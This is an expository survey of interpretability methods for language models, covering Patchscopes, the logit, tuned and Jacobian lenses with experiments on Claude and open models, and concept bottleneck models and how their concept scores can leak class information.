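Patchscopes uses the model itself to decode an activation. A researcher takes an activation from one run and inserts it into another prompt, designed to make the model describe what the activation represents. One such prompt is a list of repetitions, "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". The inserted activation replaces the one at the question mark, and the model's continuation serves as the label. This method does not require a single fixed map from activations to tokens, and the label can be several tokens long. However, Barez and colleagues warn that the inserted activation may put the model into a state that never occurred in training, which can distort the result.

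Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used Patchscopes to check the logit lens on models that write out their reasoning. At each step, they asked whether the activation already indicated the correct answer. Over 8,864 steps from three models and seven benchmarks, the two methods compared as follows:

| Result | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
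| Both methods agree | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Only Patchscopes finds the answer | 24.4% | 23.8% |
| Only the logit lens finds the answer | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative: it misses some answers but almost never finds one that Patchscopes does not. The 75.6% agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes steps where neither method found the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, more than 80% of the rise in the answer's probability usually came in the last 13% of the layers, so at mid-depth, much of the agreement probably consists of such steps.

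In the final layers, Patchscopes found the answer in many activations where the logit lens did not, even though the logit lens uses the right coordinates there and, at the very last layer, reproduces the model's actual output token more than 99% of the time. A likely reason is that an activation can contain the answer while the model is about to write something else, such as the next word of an explanation. A tuned lens might not help, since its target is also the next token. In a separate check, Li and colleagues' tuned lens, trained on only 30 examples, gave the same result as the logit lens at least 99.2% of the time.

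Patchscopes is also an imperfect standard, because the model still applies its remaining layers after the transplant and may work out an answer that the activation only partly contained. Some of the 24.4% could therefore be answers that Patchscopes helped to produce. The test also checked for one known answer, so it does not show how often the top token would be a good label for someone who doesn't know what to look for.

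Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether logit lens readouts reveal if a model is relying on its written reasoning. They took reasoning that had led Gemma-2-9B to a correct answer, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. Sometimes the model ignored the error and still answered correctly, and sometimes it followed the error to a wrong answer. At the second-to-last layer, the answer token's logit differed between these two groups by only 0.017 on average, which changes the token's odds by less than 2%.

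The activations did contain information about the difference. Classifiers trained on them identified the cases where the model had ignored the error with 79.4% accuracy, compared with about 67% for always guessing the more common outcome. For cases where it had followed the error, the best classifier reached 86.2%. These classifiers used activations from three positions in the text, but dropping any one position lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 points, so the extra positions probably don't explain their success. A single answer token is unlikely to express whether a model is relying on a particular step, so a flat logit lens readout is weak evidence that the information is missing.

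### English as an internal language

A popular claim is that multilingual language models think in English and translate just before producing output. Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, so the claim depends on what the lens's labels mean.

Wendler and colleagues studied Llama-2, whose training data was almost 90% English. One task was to translate single words between two non-English languages. Each prompt contained four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word such as "fleur" (flower). To measure the probability of a word in both languages, the researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. In the 80-layer model, neither language stood out in layers 1 to 40. In layers 41 to 70, the English word "flower" was more probable than the Chinese one. The Chinese word became more probable only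 in the last ten layers. The prompts contained no English, so the model could not have copied the English word from them.

The pattern also appeared when the model had to fill in a missing word, and with German, French and Russian as target languages. It is therefore well established that Llama-2's middle layers yield English words on such tasks. Wendler and colleagues suggest that these layers represent concepts that are not words of any language, and that the concepts lie closer to English tokens because of the training data. They do not conclude that the model translates into English first.

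A two-dimensional example shows how this could work. Let the horizontal axis stand for language and the vertical axis for the concept of a flower. Suppose the English token is at (−0.6, 0.8) and the Chinese token at (0.8, 0.6). An activation at (0, 1) represents the concept without any language, but it scores 0.8 with the English token and 0.6 with the Chinese one, so its label is "flower". If later layers add the target language and move the activation to (0.6, 0.8), the scores become 0.28 and 0.96, and the label switches to Chinese. The readout passes through English even though the activation never moved towards the English side. This happens because every word in the vocabulary belongs to some language, so a language-neutral concept gets its label from the nearest one.

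The logit lens could also favour English if English tokens have longer vectors. Suppose "flower" and its Chinese counterpart both have a cosine similarity of 0.1 with an activation, but the vector for "flower" is longer by one standard deviation. Its logit is then about 2.1 higher, which makes it eight times as probable. Length can't be the whole explanation, because it is the same in every layer and would not pick out the correct translation from thousands of English words. But it could determine which language ranks first when an activation is about equally close to both words. Ranking the tokens by cosine similarity instead of by logit would test this.

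How the model splits words into tokens seems to matter too. All the chosen Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. When the task was only to repeat a word, the probability of the Chinese word rose at least as fast as that of the English one, whereas in the other languages the English word rose first. This suggests that part of the detour through English arises where the target language has no token of its own for the concept. A tuned lens could not settle this. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because training it to match the final Chinese output would remove the English phase they wanted to study.

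Later studies suggest that the English phase varies between models. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to the first token of written reasoning in three models. Qwen-3 shifted to English tokens at an earlier layer than Swallow and CAT-Thinking. Swallow and CAT-Thinking had similar readouts until the last few layers, where Swallow shifted to English tokens and CAT-Thinking to non-English ones. The study distinguishes only between English and non-English tokens because Japanese and Chinese share many characters, and it describes its logit lens evidence as suggestive rather than causal.

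*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) provides the strongest evidence for a real preference for English. It measured the probability of English function words, such as "the". When the target language was Norwegian Nynorsk, their combined probability rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. Function words have little meaning of their own, so a language-neutral concept lying near an English noun would not explain the rise. When the target was Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at 5–10% until layer 23, then climbed to 97% by layer 33.

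The study also used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another and measures how the output changes. Patching began to affect the output at mostly the same layers where the readouts changed, so the English phase is probably not just a product of the unembedding's geometry. The study interprets this phase as a default to English and other well-represented languages in Latin script, which the model later overrides if the target language is different. English was the starting language in these examples, so some of the preference may come from the prompt. The model could also have a default output language and still reason about what to write in a language-neutral way.

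## The Jacobian lens

Like the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens corrects the logit lens at each layer. It calculates the correction from how small changes to the layer's activations affect the output, without training on the model's final predictions. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested it on the company's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

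### From a middle layer to the output

Suppose we add a small vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual-stream vector at that position. Through attention, it also shifts the final vectors at later positions $t'$. For a small enough $\delta$, each shift is approximately a matrix times $\delta$:

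$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx G_{t \to t'}\,\delta.$$

The matrix $G_{t \to t'}$ is the Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one coordinate of the final vector at $t'$ changes with one coordinate of $h_{\ell,t}$. The Jacobian differs between prompts and positions because the model is nonlinear, so Gurnee and colleagues take an average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\bigl[G_{t \to t'}\bigr], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

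The average covers all starting positions, the same and all later positions for the effect, and 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens that resemble the model's training data. The result is one matrix per layer. To label an activation, we multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr),$$

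where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens serve as the label.

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. For an effect at the same position, the Jacobian is the identity plus the rates at which the later layers' updates change with $h_\ell$, and the logit lens keeps only the identity. In the earlier toy example, where later layers rotated "cat" by 90 degrees, the Jacobian is that rotation, so the Jacobian lens returns "cat" where the logit lens returned "dog".

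Averaging the Jacobian over prompts reduces the influence of how the model uses a concept in any one prompt. Suppose the model has to give the opposite of a word in one of ten prompts. In that prompt, strengthening the direction for "hot" raises the score of "cold" by 1. In the other nine, it raises the score of "hot" by 0.3. We would label the direction "cold" if we used only the Jacobian from the opposite-word prompt, but "hot" if we used the average, because the average increases are 0.27 for "hot" and 0.1 for "cold".

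### Closeness as an effect on the output

Let $w_k$ be the unembedding vector of token $k$, with the normalisation's learned factors folded in. Apart from a rescaling that all tokens share, the token's score is

$$w_k \cdot J_\ell h = v_k \cdot h, \qquad v_k = J_\ell^\top w_k.$$

Each token therefore has its own lens vector $v_k$ at each layer, and the method ranks tokens by the inner product of their lens vectors with the activation. Adding a small $\delta$ to the activation changes a token's score by $v_k \cdot \delta$ on average. For a $\delta$ of fixed length, this change is greatest when $\delta$ points along $v_k$. The lens vector is thus the steepest first-order steering direction for its token across contexts, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out.

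A high lens score estimates an effect, whereas closeness in CLIP's space shows only resemblance. The estimate is that adding a little of this activation in many different contexts would, on average, make the token more likely, either now or later in the text.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the model as having such a word "on its mind", which is a broader claim than the formula supports. The formula estimates the effect of small changes, averaged over contexts. Showing what later layers do with the activation in a particular prompt requires an intervention.

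### Tests of verbal report

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as a sport, and then name it in a single word. Just before one answer, "Soccer" ranked highly in the lens, and the model did answer "Soccer". To test whether the lens vector had a causal role, they exchanged it for another. If $V$ has the lens vectors of the two words as its columns and $V^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse, then $c = V^\dagger h$ gives the amount of each vector in the activation. The edited activation is

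$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. An activation with 3 units of "Soccer" and 0.5 of "Rugby" ends up with 0.5 and 3, and everything outside those two directions stays the same. After this swap at every token position, the model answered "Rugby".

In the full test, the new word was always outside the model's ten most likely answers before the swap, and the swap moved it into the top five in 88% of trials. Some success was expected, because a lens vector is defined in a way that makes it good at raising its token's score. A more informative question is whether the rest of the model's representation of a concept could have the same effect.

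Gurnee and colleagues obtained concept vectors without using the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model responded to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then approximated each concept vector with a sum of 16 lens vectors with non-negative weights. This sum is the vector's lens component, and the rest is the remainder. With all edits rescaled to the same size, swapping the lens components succeeded in 59% of trials and swapping the remainders in 5%.

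Even that 5% could depend on the lens vectors, because later layers might recover the concept from the remainder and write it back along those vectors. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a clamp, which reset the relevant lens coordinates at every position and layer to their values from an unedited run. The remainder's success rate fell to zero.

Another experiment tested whether a lens vector forces the model to say its word. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have inserted a thought into its activations, and added a lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", at the user's message. In most trials the model named the inserted concept when it reported what it had detected. It did not say "lightning" earlier in its reply, which supports interpreting the label as a word the model could say when the context calls for it.

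### Swapping a step in the reasoning

By definition, the lens measures something close to naming a chosen word. Reasoning is a harder test because the relevant concept may appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, and swapping that representation for the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

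On 50 such two-step questions, the swap changed the model's top output to the answer that fitted the new concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The vector for "ant" might already contain some of the direction for "6", in which case the edit would supply the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers' own lens vectors at different depths. The swap of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than the swap of the answer, which would be surprising if both worked by inserting the answer.

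They also split representations of the intermediate concepts into two parts, as in the report test. This time they averaged activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways, and used 25 lens vectors for the lens component. The results for both tests were:

| What was swapped | Report: new word in top five | Reasoning: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors of the two words | 88% | 60% |
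| Lens component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with clamp | 0% | 6% |

The 28% result shows that the remainder affects reasoning, and the clamp suggests that most of this effect passes through the lens vectors. But resetting the coordinates may also keep the original concept at its usual strength, which would counteract the swap, so blocking that route may not account for the whole drop to 6%.

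If a lens vector represents a concept in a general way, the same edit should work for different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred when the original word's lens vector was only weakly present in the activation, so when the lens score is low, the vector may not capture the concept the model is using.

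### What the lens leaves out

The lens component held only 6–7% of a typical concept vector's variance. For ordinary activations, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much more variance a small set of lens vectors explained than the same number of random directions. In the middle layers, where about 25 lens vectors were active at a time, the excess never rose above 10%. The swap results show that this small share can strongly affect the model's reports and reasoning, but a list of top tokens still leaves most of the activation undescribed.

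Some of the undescribed part may belong to the same concept. Suppose a layer stores concept A along (1, 0) and concept B along (0.6, 0.8). Later layers can detect A without interference from B by using (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to B. That direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with the direction that stores A. A lens vector depends on how later layers respond, so it need not match the stored direction. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compares lens vectors with the directions that encode hidden states and, separately, with the directions that decode them.

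Only a small fraction of SAE features had decoder vectors that aligned with a few lens vectors. Many of the others tracked syntax and other low-level properties of the text. The lens would still give every feature a top token, so labeling an SAE feature this way requires checking that the feature lies near the lens vectors.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these layers lack content that the model could put into words, or store it in a form that the averaged Jacobian misses. In the last few layers, the readouts switch to the next token. Some top tokens in the middle layers also make no sense to a reader, and the researchers have not measured how often this happens.

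As with the logit lens, the candidate labels are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put the two together. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" could all rank highly without any indication of which describes which.

A model can also use a property whose name never appears in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model gave an adjective, but "adjective" was not among the top ten lens tokens at any position in the passage. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, related tokens appeared at three positions in the same passage. Similarly, in a test of verb tense, "past" appeared only when the question was about when the events took place.

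In an experiment on line lengths, the model continued 11 passages with fixed-width lines and broke its lines at about the right column, while almost no number tokens appeared in the lens. Swapping the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long a line was, number tokens appeared in the lens and the same swap changed the answer, in one case from 46 to 65.

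A word can also appear in the lens when the current task doesn't depend on it. When the model processed a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the language the model named, but the model still continued the text in fluent Spanish. A word's presence in the lens is therefore weak evidence that the current task depends on it, and the model may still have information when the corresponding word is absent.

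### Comparison with the logit and tuned lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate concept, including two-step questions, word associations, arithmetic, translation and planned rhymes. They counted how often the concept appeared among the top tokens at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step questions and word associations, and larger on the others. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost none of the concepts on word associations and rhymes.

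One question had "Mars" as its hidden step and "red" as its answer. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but gave unrelated fragments below a depth of 58%. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onwards, which fits the earlier objection that it reports the answer too soon.

The Jacobian lens also did better in intervention tests. On two-step questions, removing its direction for the intermediate concept changed the output distribution about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the logit or tuned lens direction. Swapping its directions changed the answer more often than swapping those of the other two lenses in all three Claude models.

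The ranking reverses for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. In the early layers, the tuned lens's advantage comes almost entirely from adding a vector that is the same for every input, so it can predict better than the logit lens at those depths without extracting more information from the activation.

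These comparisons are good evidence that the Jacobian lens can find a concept the researcher already expects. They are weaker evidence that the top token correctly labels an unknown activation, because counting how often the right concept appears does not penalise irrelevant tokens that appear alongside it.

### Nanda's review and replication

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, accepts that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the Jacobian lens gives useful, approximate access to it.

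Nanda also proposes a reason why Jacobians work better than regression, which the tuned lens uses. Regression predicts what the final layer usually contains when a concept is present, so it includes everything that later layers tend to compute from the concept. A Jacobian measures the effect of making the concept very slightly stronger, a change usually too small to trigger that further computation.

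Suppose that "spider" has strength 0 or 1 in an activation, and a later layer writes "eight" only if the strength is above 0.5. In a regression, "eight" rises by 1 whenever "spider" does. But a tiny change from 0 or 1 does not cross the threshold, so the Jacobian for "eight" is zero. The "spider" component continues along the residual stream and still affects the score of "spider".

The example depends on the strengths staying away from the threshold. If the strengths were Gaussian, some would fall close to it, and the averaged Jacobian would match the regression coefficient. This follows from Stein's lemma, which equates the average rate of change with the regression coefficient when the inputs are Gaussian. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a result of this type to connect the Jacobian lens to the best linear readout, and works out how nonlinearity and non-Gaussian activations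 make the two differ.

Including later tokens helps too. After reading "Michael Jordan", a model may retrieve "basketball", a word that is unlikely to come next but could easily come later. Nanda notes that versions of the lens limited to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens in the paper's tests, though Gurnee and colleagues found them more readable in some earlier layers.

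Nanda considers two simpler explanations for the two-step swaps. A model might answer a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne by adding a general "French" direction to an "is a capital" direction, without identifying France as a separate step. Or the vectors for "France" and "Paris" might be similar, so that changing one partly changes the other. If either were right, swapping the answer should work about as well as swapping the country at the same depth. In the Claude experiments, swapping the intermediate concept worked much better in the relevant layers, which counts against both. Nanda's own reproduction was less clear, since the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

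Nanda found the arithmetic results especially convincing. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 highest, then 42 about eight layers later, and finally 49. Gurnee and colleagues also intervened with vectors they had obtained without the lens, and these interventions worked at the same depths, which an artefact of the Jacobian would not explain.

The replication used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from a different company. Nanda and two collaborators computed the lens from 25 prompts of 128 tokens each and reproduced the core findings. So few prompts can be enough because the lens's quality levels off quickly as prompts are added. In the original experiments, it already beat the logit and tuned lenses with ten prompts.

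Many of Qwen's tokens are Chinese phrases, so the lens could return labels that an English vocabulary would probably lack. Tokens meaning "what does it mean" ranked highly on ambiguous text, such as a line break that might indicate a poem. Subtracting their lens vectors made the model worse at resolving the ambiguity. The finding is preliminary, but it illustrates how the choice of tokens limits which concepts the lens can name.

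Nanda still expects the lens to miss concepts and produce many false positives, and recommends it more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. Errors in a lens vector should matter more when researchers use it to edit activations, because ablating an inaccurate vector removes only part of the concept, and steering with it adds the error along with the concept.

### Tests on open models

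In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) tested both kinds of lens vector on Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model with 34 layers. In prompts that asked for a country's capital, they swapped one country for another at a single token and layer. Swaps using Jacobian lens vectors produced the new country's capital for 73% of pairs, compared with 2% for logit lens vectors at the same layer. For questions about which company makes a product, the rates were 45% and 16%.

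Swaps with either lens almost always failed when the task was to give an antonym or a French translation. Copying the whole activation from a prompt with the new word worked for 80–88% of pairs, so the activation did contain the information. Zahedi and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens ranked these words poorly even at their own tokens, especially words with many dictionary senses. They suggest that averaging is responsible, because a word like "flat", unlike a name, does not have similar effects in most contexts.

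One possible remedy is to average only over similar contexts. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe a variant, the J++-lens, that sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, computes a separate average Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the results with learned weights.

Logit lens vectors worked better for a different kind of edit, in which Zahedi and colleagues scaled a word's vector to the length of the last token's activation and added it to that activation. With logit lens vectors, this made the word the top prediction at least 90% of the time from layers 6–8 onwards. Jacobian lens vectors reached that rate only from layers 22–30. This is compatible with the steepest-direction result because that result concerns small changes averaged over contexts and later positions, whereas this edit was large and its success depended only on the next token.

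In one experiment, the Jacobian lens showed a concept in two places, but the model used it in only one. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the lens showed "Texas" both at "Dallas" and, in later layers, at the final word. Across 40 pairs of such questions about American cities, swapping the state at the city token produced the new state's capital 92% of the time. The same swap at the final word succeeded at most 8% of the time.

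*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) used the lens on Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. The study examined 25 cases in which the model had repeated a falsehood from the prompt although the true answer still ranked highly in the lens. Removing the false word's lens vector restored the correct answer in 11 cases. Removing a random direction, an unrelated word's vector or the true word's vector restored it in none.

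This shows that the false word's direction affected the output, but is weaker evidence for the Jacobian correction itself. Davide and Collovà report that directions taken straight from the unembedding can serve the same purpose. Removing the direction may also have worked mainly by making the model less likely to output the false word, which would leave the true one as the next-best candidate.

### Concepts of several tokens

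Adding or averaging token vectors is a poor way to extend the lens to phrases. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that this would give "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector, and that the single token "black" cannot distinguish "black hole" from "black coffee".

Gurnee and colleagues propose a template lens for words and phrases chosen in advance. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that the word would naturally complete. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of each passage and computed

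$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average activation for word $w$, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over all passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that stabilises the calculation. The result is a direction that separates contexts where the model is about to say $w$ from other contexts.

On 126 two-step questions, the Jacobian lens was good at finding the intermediate word when it was a single token but did much worse on longer words, while the template lens worked about equally well at every length. Replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the answer to a question about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. However, the template lens relies on correlations instead of Jacobians, and it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate one, as the tuned lens does. A few words also ranked near the top for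 many unrelated texts, much like hubs in CLIP's space, and the researchers simply removed them from the vocabulary list.

The oracle lens needs no fixed list of labels. One trained model proposes phrases for an activation, and another converts each phrase into a template vector. The first model is trained to propose sets of phrases whose vectors, in a weighted sum, reconstruct the activation well. On code with a bug, the phrases included "delete keys while iterating", which is far more specific than a list of single tokens. After rescaling to even out the variance across directions, the vectors explained 31% of the variance on average, so even these longer labels leave most of the activation unexplained.

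## Concept bottlenecks and concept leakage

The methods so far name the parts of a trained network. For a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the designer chooses a list of named concepts first, and the model must score those concepts and predict the class from the scores alone. A bird classifier might score "curved beak" and "red wing" before it picks a species. A user can then see which concepts led to a prediction and correct a score that looks wrong. Both benefits depend on the scores measuring the concepts they are named after.

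### From human labels to CLIP scores

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the term "concept bottleneck" in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They trained their models on images that people had labelled with concepts, including CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Such labelling takes a lot of work, since a task with 100 concepts needs 100 judgments per image.

Later designs had a language model write the concepts. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, trace this change to LaBo in 2023. Label-Free CBM, from the same year, extended the approach to backbones (the networks that turn images into embeddings) other than CLIP. The language model is given only the class names, so it can propose concepts that no image could show, such as "warm to the touch", which De Santis and colleagues found on the list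 for a set of skin photographs.

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, outlines how Label-Free CBM works:

1. A language model proposes concepts for the classes, and a filter removes unsuitable ones. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, this gives 892 concepts.
2. A frozen backbone turns each image $x$ into an embedding $f(x)$.
3. CLIP scores the training images against every concept, and a linear layer $W_c$ learns to reproduce those scores from $f(x)$.
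4. The method shifts and rescales each concept's scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
5. A second linear layer $W_f$, in which most weights are zero, turns the concept scores into class scores. The highest class score wins.

Suppose a new photograph scores 2.0 for "long legs", 1.5 for "grey feathers" and −1.0 for "webbed feet". If the weights for "heron" are 0.8, 0.4 and −0.5, the heron score is 1.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.7. If the weights for "duck" are −0.6, 0 and 0.9, the duck score is −1.2 + 0 − 0.9 = −2.1. The model predicts "heron", and the explanation gives long legs as the main reason because they contributed 1.6 of the heron score of 2.7.

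No person checks whether the concepts are in the pictures, so the third step inherits CLIP's mistakes, including its high scores for concepts that are absent.

### Why the names can be irrelevant

Let the embedding have $d$ dimensions, and let there be $K$ concepts and $L$ classes. The concept scores are $W_c f(x)$, so the class scores are

$$W_f W_c f(x).$$

The product $W_f W_c$ is a single $L \times d$ matrix, so the model is a linear classifier on the embedding no matter how many concepts it uses.

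It can also be any linear classifier on the embedding if $W_c$ has rank $d$, which requires at least as many concepts as dimensions. In that case $W_c$ has a left inverse, a matrix $W_c^{+}$ with $W_c^{+} W_c = I$. Take any linear classifier $W$ and set $W_f = W W_c^{+}$. Then

$$W_f W_c f(x) = W W_c^{+} W_c f(x) = W f(x).$$

The final layer undoes the concept layer and classifies as if the concepts were not there. The derivation holds whatever the concepts are called. Standardising the scores does not prevent this, because the final layer can also undo a shift and a rescaling.

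For example, let the embedding be $(a, b)$, where $a$ measures how cat-like an image is and $b$ how dog-like. Suppose two concepts with meaningless names, "blorv" and "quipt", have scores $a + b$ and $a - b$. Half the sum of these scores is $a$ and half their difference is $b$, so the final layer can recover both class scores exactly.

With fewer concepts than dimensions, $W_c$ discards part of the embedding, and $W_f$ cannot recover it. This may barely reduce accuracy, because only differences between class scores affect the prediction, and for $L$ classes these depend on at most $L - 1$ directions in the embedding. A classifier can still be accurate if the concept layer roughly preserves those directions. De Santis and colleagues cite earlier studies in which an unrestricted final layer kept full accuracy once the number of concepts reached about half the number of dimensions.

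A sparse final layer is a stronger restriction because undoing the concept layer usually takes many nonzero weights per class. In the example, the cat score needs both "blorv" and "quipt", and with only one nonzero weight it could only be a multiple of one of the two mixtures. Sparsity makes the names harder to ignore, but it does not make a concept score match its name.

### Random words as concepts

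Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) call this collapse the linearity problem in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. To test how much it matters in practice, they built CBMs for ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, from concepts unrelated to the pictures. One list held 2,500 random strings of letters, and the other held words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. The target scores came from SAIL, an image–text model similar to CLIP. With linear layers throughout, the CBMs built from each list were over 85% accurate, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier applied directly to the embedding. The explanations for these mostly correct predictions included concepts such as "jurisprudentes".

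Tapli and colleagues then made the concept encoder nonlinear by placing a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, between two linear layers, so the matrices no longer merged into one. Relevant concepts gave 85.5% accuracy, and random strings now gave about 25 points less. But random strings still gave roughly 60%, far above the 1% expected from guessing.

The same algebra suggests why so much of the accuracy remains. SAIL's scores are inner products between its own image embedding $e(x)$ and the text embeddings of the strings, so we can write them as $T e(x)$. If the nonlinear encoder reproduced these scores perfectly, the class scores would be $W_f T e(x)$, which is a linear classifier on SAIL's embedding. The ReLU therefore removes the shortcut through $f(x)$ but leaves one through $e(x)$. The 25-point drop may occur because the encoder cannot reproduce the small differences between the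 scores of random strings accurately enough.

Tapli and colleagues also propose checking the concept list before training. They turn each image's 100 highest concept scores into probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all are equal. On ImageNet100, the average entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The gap was much smaller on CUB, with 4.31 for the annotated bird attributes and 4.49 for Roman law. The check can expose an unsuitable list, but it cannot show whether a trained model uses the concepts as named.

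Leakage can also enter through the training labels. VLG-CBM, a 2024 method, uses an object detector to find each concept in the training images, which should tie the concept to something visible. To save work, it searches for a concept only in images of the class for which the language model proposed it. If the language model proposed "long legs" only for herons, every positive example of long legs is a photograph of a heron, and the concept layer in effect learns to detect herons.

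When De Santis and colleagues replaced VLG-CBM's concepts with random words, the model came close to the 76.7% accuracy of an unrestricted classifier on CUB while relying on only one or two concepts per prediction. Sparsity does not prevent leakage here, because the final layer can identify a class from a single concept that stands for it. When they annotated every concept across all images, accuracy dropped substantially with both real and random concepts, and real concepts did slightly better than random ones when the model could use only a few.

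### Measuring leakage

Concept leakage means that the concept scores carry information about the class that the named concepts do not contain. When the concepts are random words, all the information the scores carry about the class is leakage. Leakage is harder to see with real concepts. Herons and storks both have long legs, so that concept cannot separate them. Suppose the model scores "long legs" at about 0.7 for herons and 0.9 for storks. Both scores mean "yes", but the final layer can still separate the birds by placing a boundary at 0.8, and long legs will then appear in the explanation as the difference.

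One measure compares the model's accuracy with the best accuracy that the true concepts allow. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the surplus,

$$\Lambda = \max(\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{model}} - \mathrm{ACC}_{\text{true concepts}},\ 0).$$

They tested it on small pictures of clothing with eight concepts. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all count as "Tops", so a classifier given only the true concepts can't tell them apart, and its accuracy can be at most 60%. An ordinary CBM reached 91%, a surplus of 31 points. The surplus is direct evidence of leakage, but the measure works only where the true concepts leave some classes undecided. In the version of CUB that Kalampalikis and colleagues used, the true concepts always identify the species, so the surplus is zero however much the scores leak.

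Park avoided this problem by giving each training image the concept labels of another image at random and retraining the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the picture or its class, so a model that depends on their meaning should do no better than chance. On CIFAR-100, Label-Free CBM scored 65.3% with shuffled concepts and 64.8% with the correct ones. A hard CBM, which passes only yes-or-no concept values to the final layer, fell to 1%, which is chance level.

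For this test, Park had to switch off a safeguard in Label-Free CBM that removes concepts the linear layer cannot predict, because it would have removed all of them. The complete method would therefore have rejected the shuffled labels, but the result still shows that Label-Free CBM's class accuracy is not evidence that its concepts mean anything. A likely explanation is that training on shuffled scores leaves $W_c$ close to random, the standardisation step magnifies the tiny outputs, and 892 random mixtures of the embedding are enough to recover the classes.

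In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) measured leakage in individual concepts with two information-theoretic scores. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the class compared with its true value, averaged over concepts. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other. In one training run, concept-task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary CBM and 0.108 for ProbCBM, a variant with probabilistic concept vectors. It was 0.002 for an energy-based variant, but that model predicts the class straight from the image until someone corrects a concept. A low score can therefore mean that the model doesn't use its bottleneck. Each score also covers only one or two concepts at a time, so both could miss information spread thinly over hundreds.

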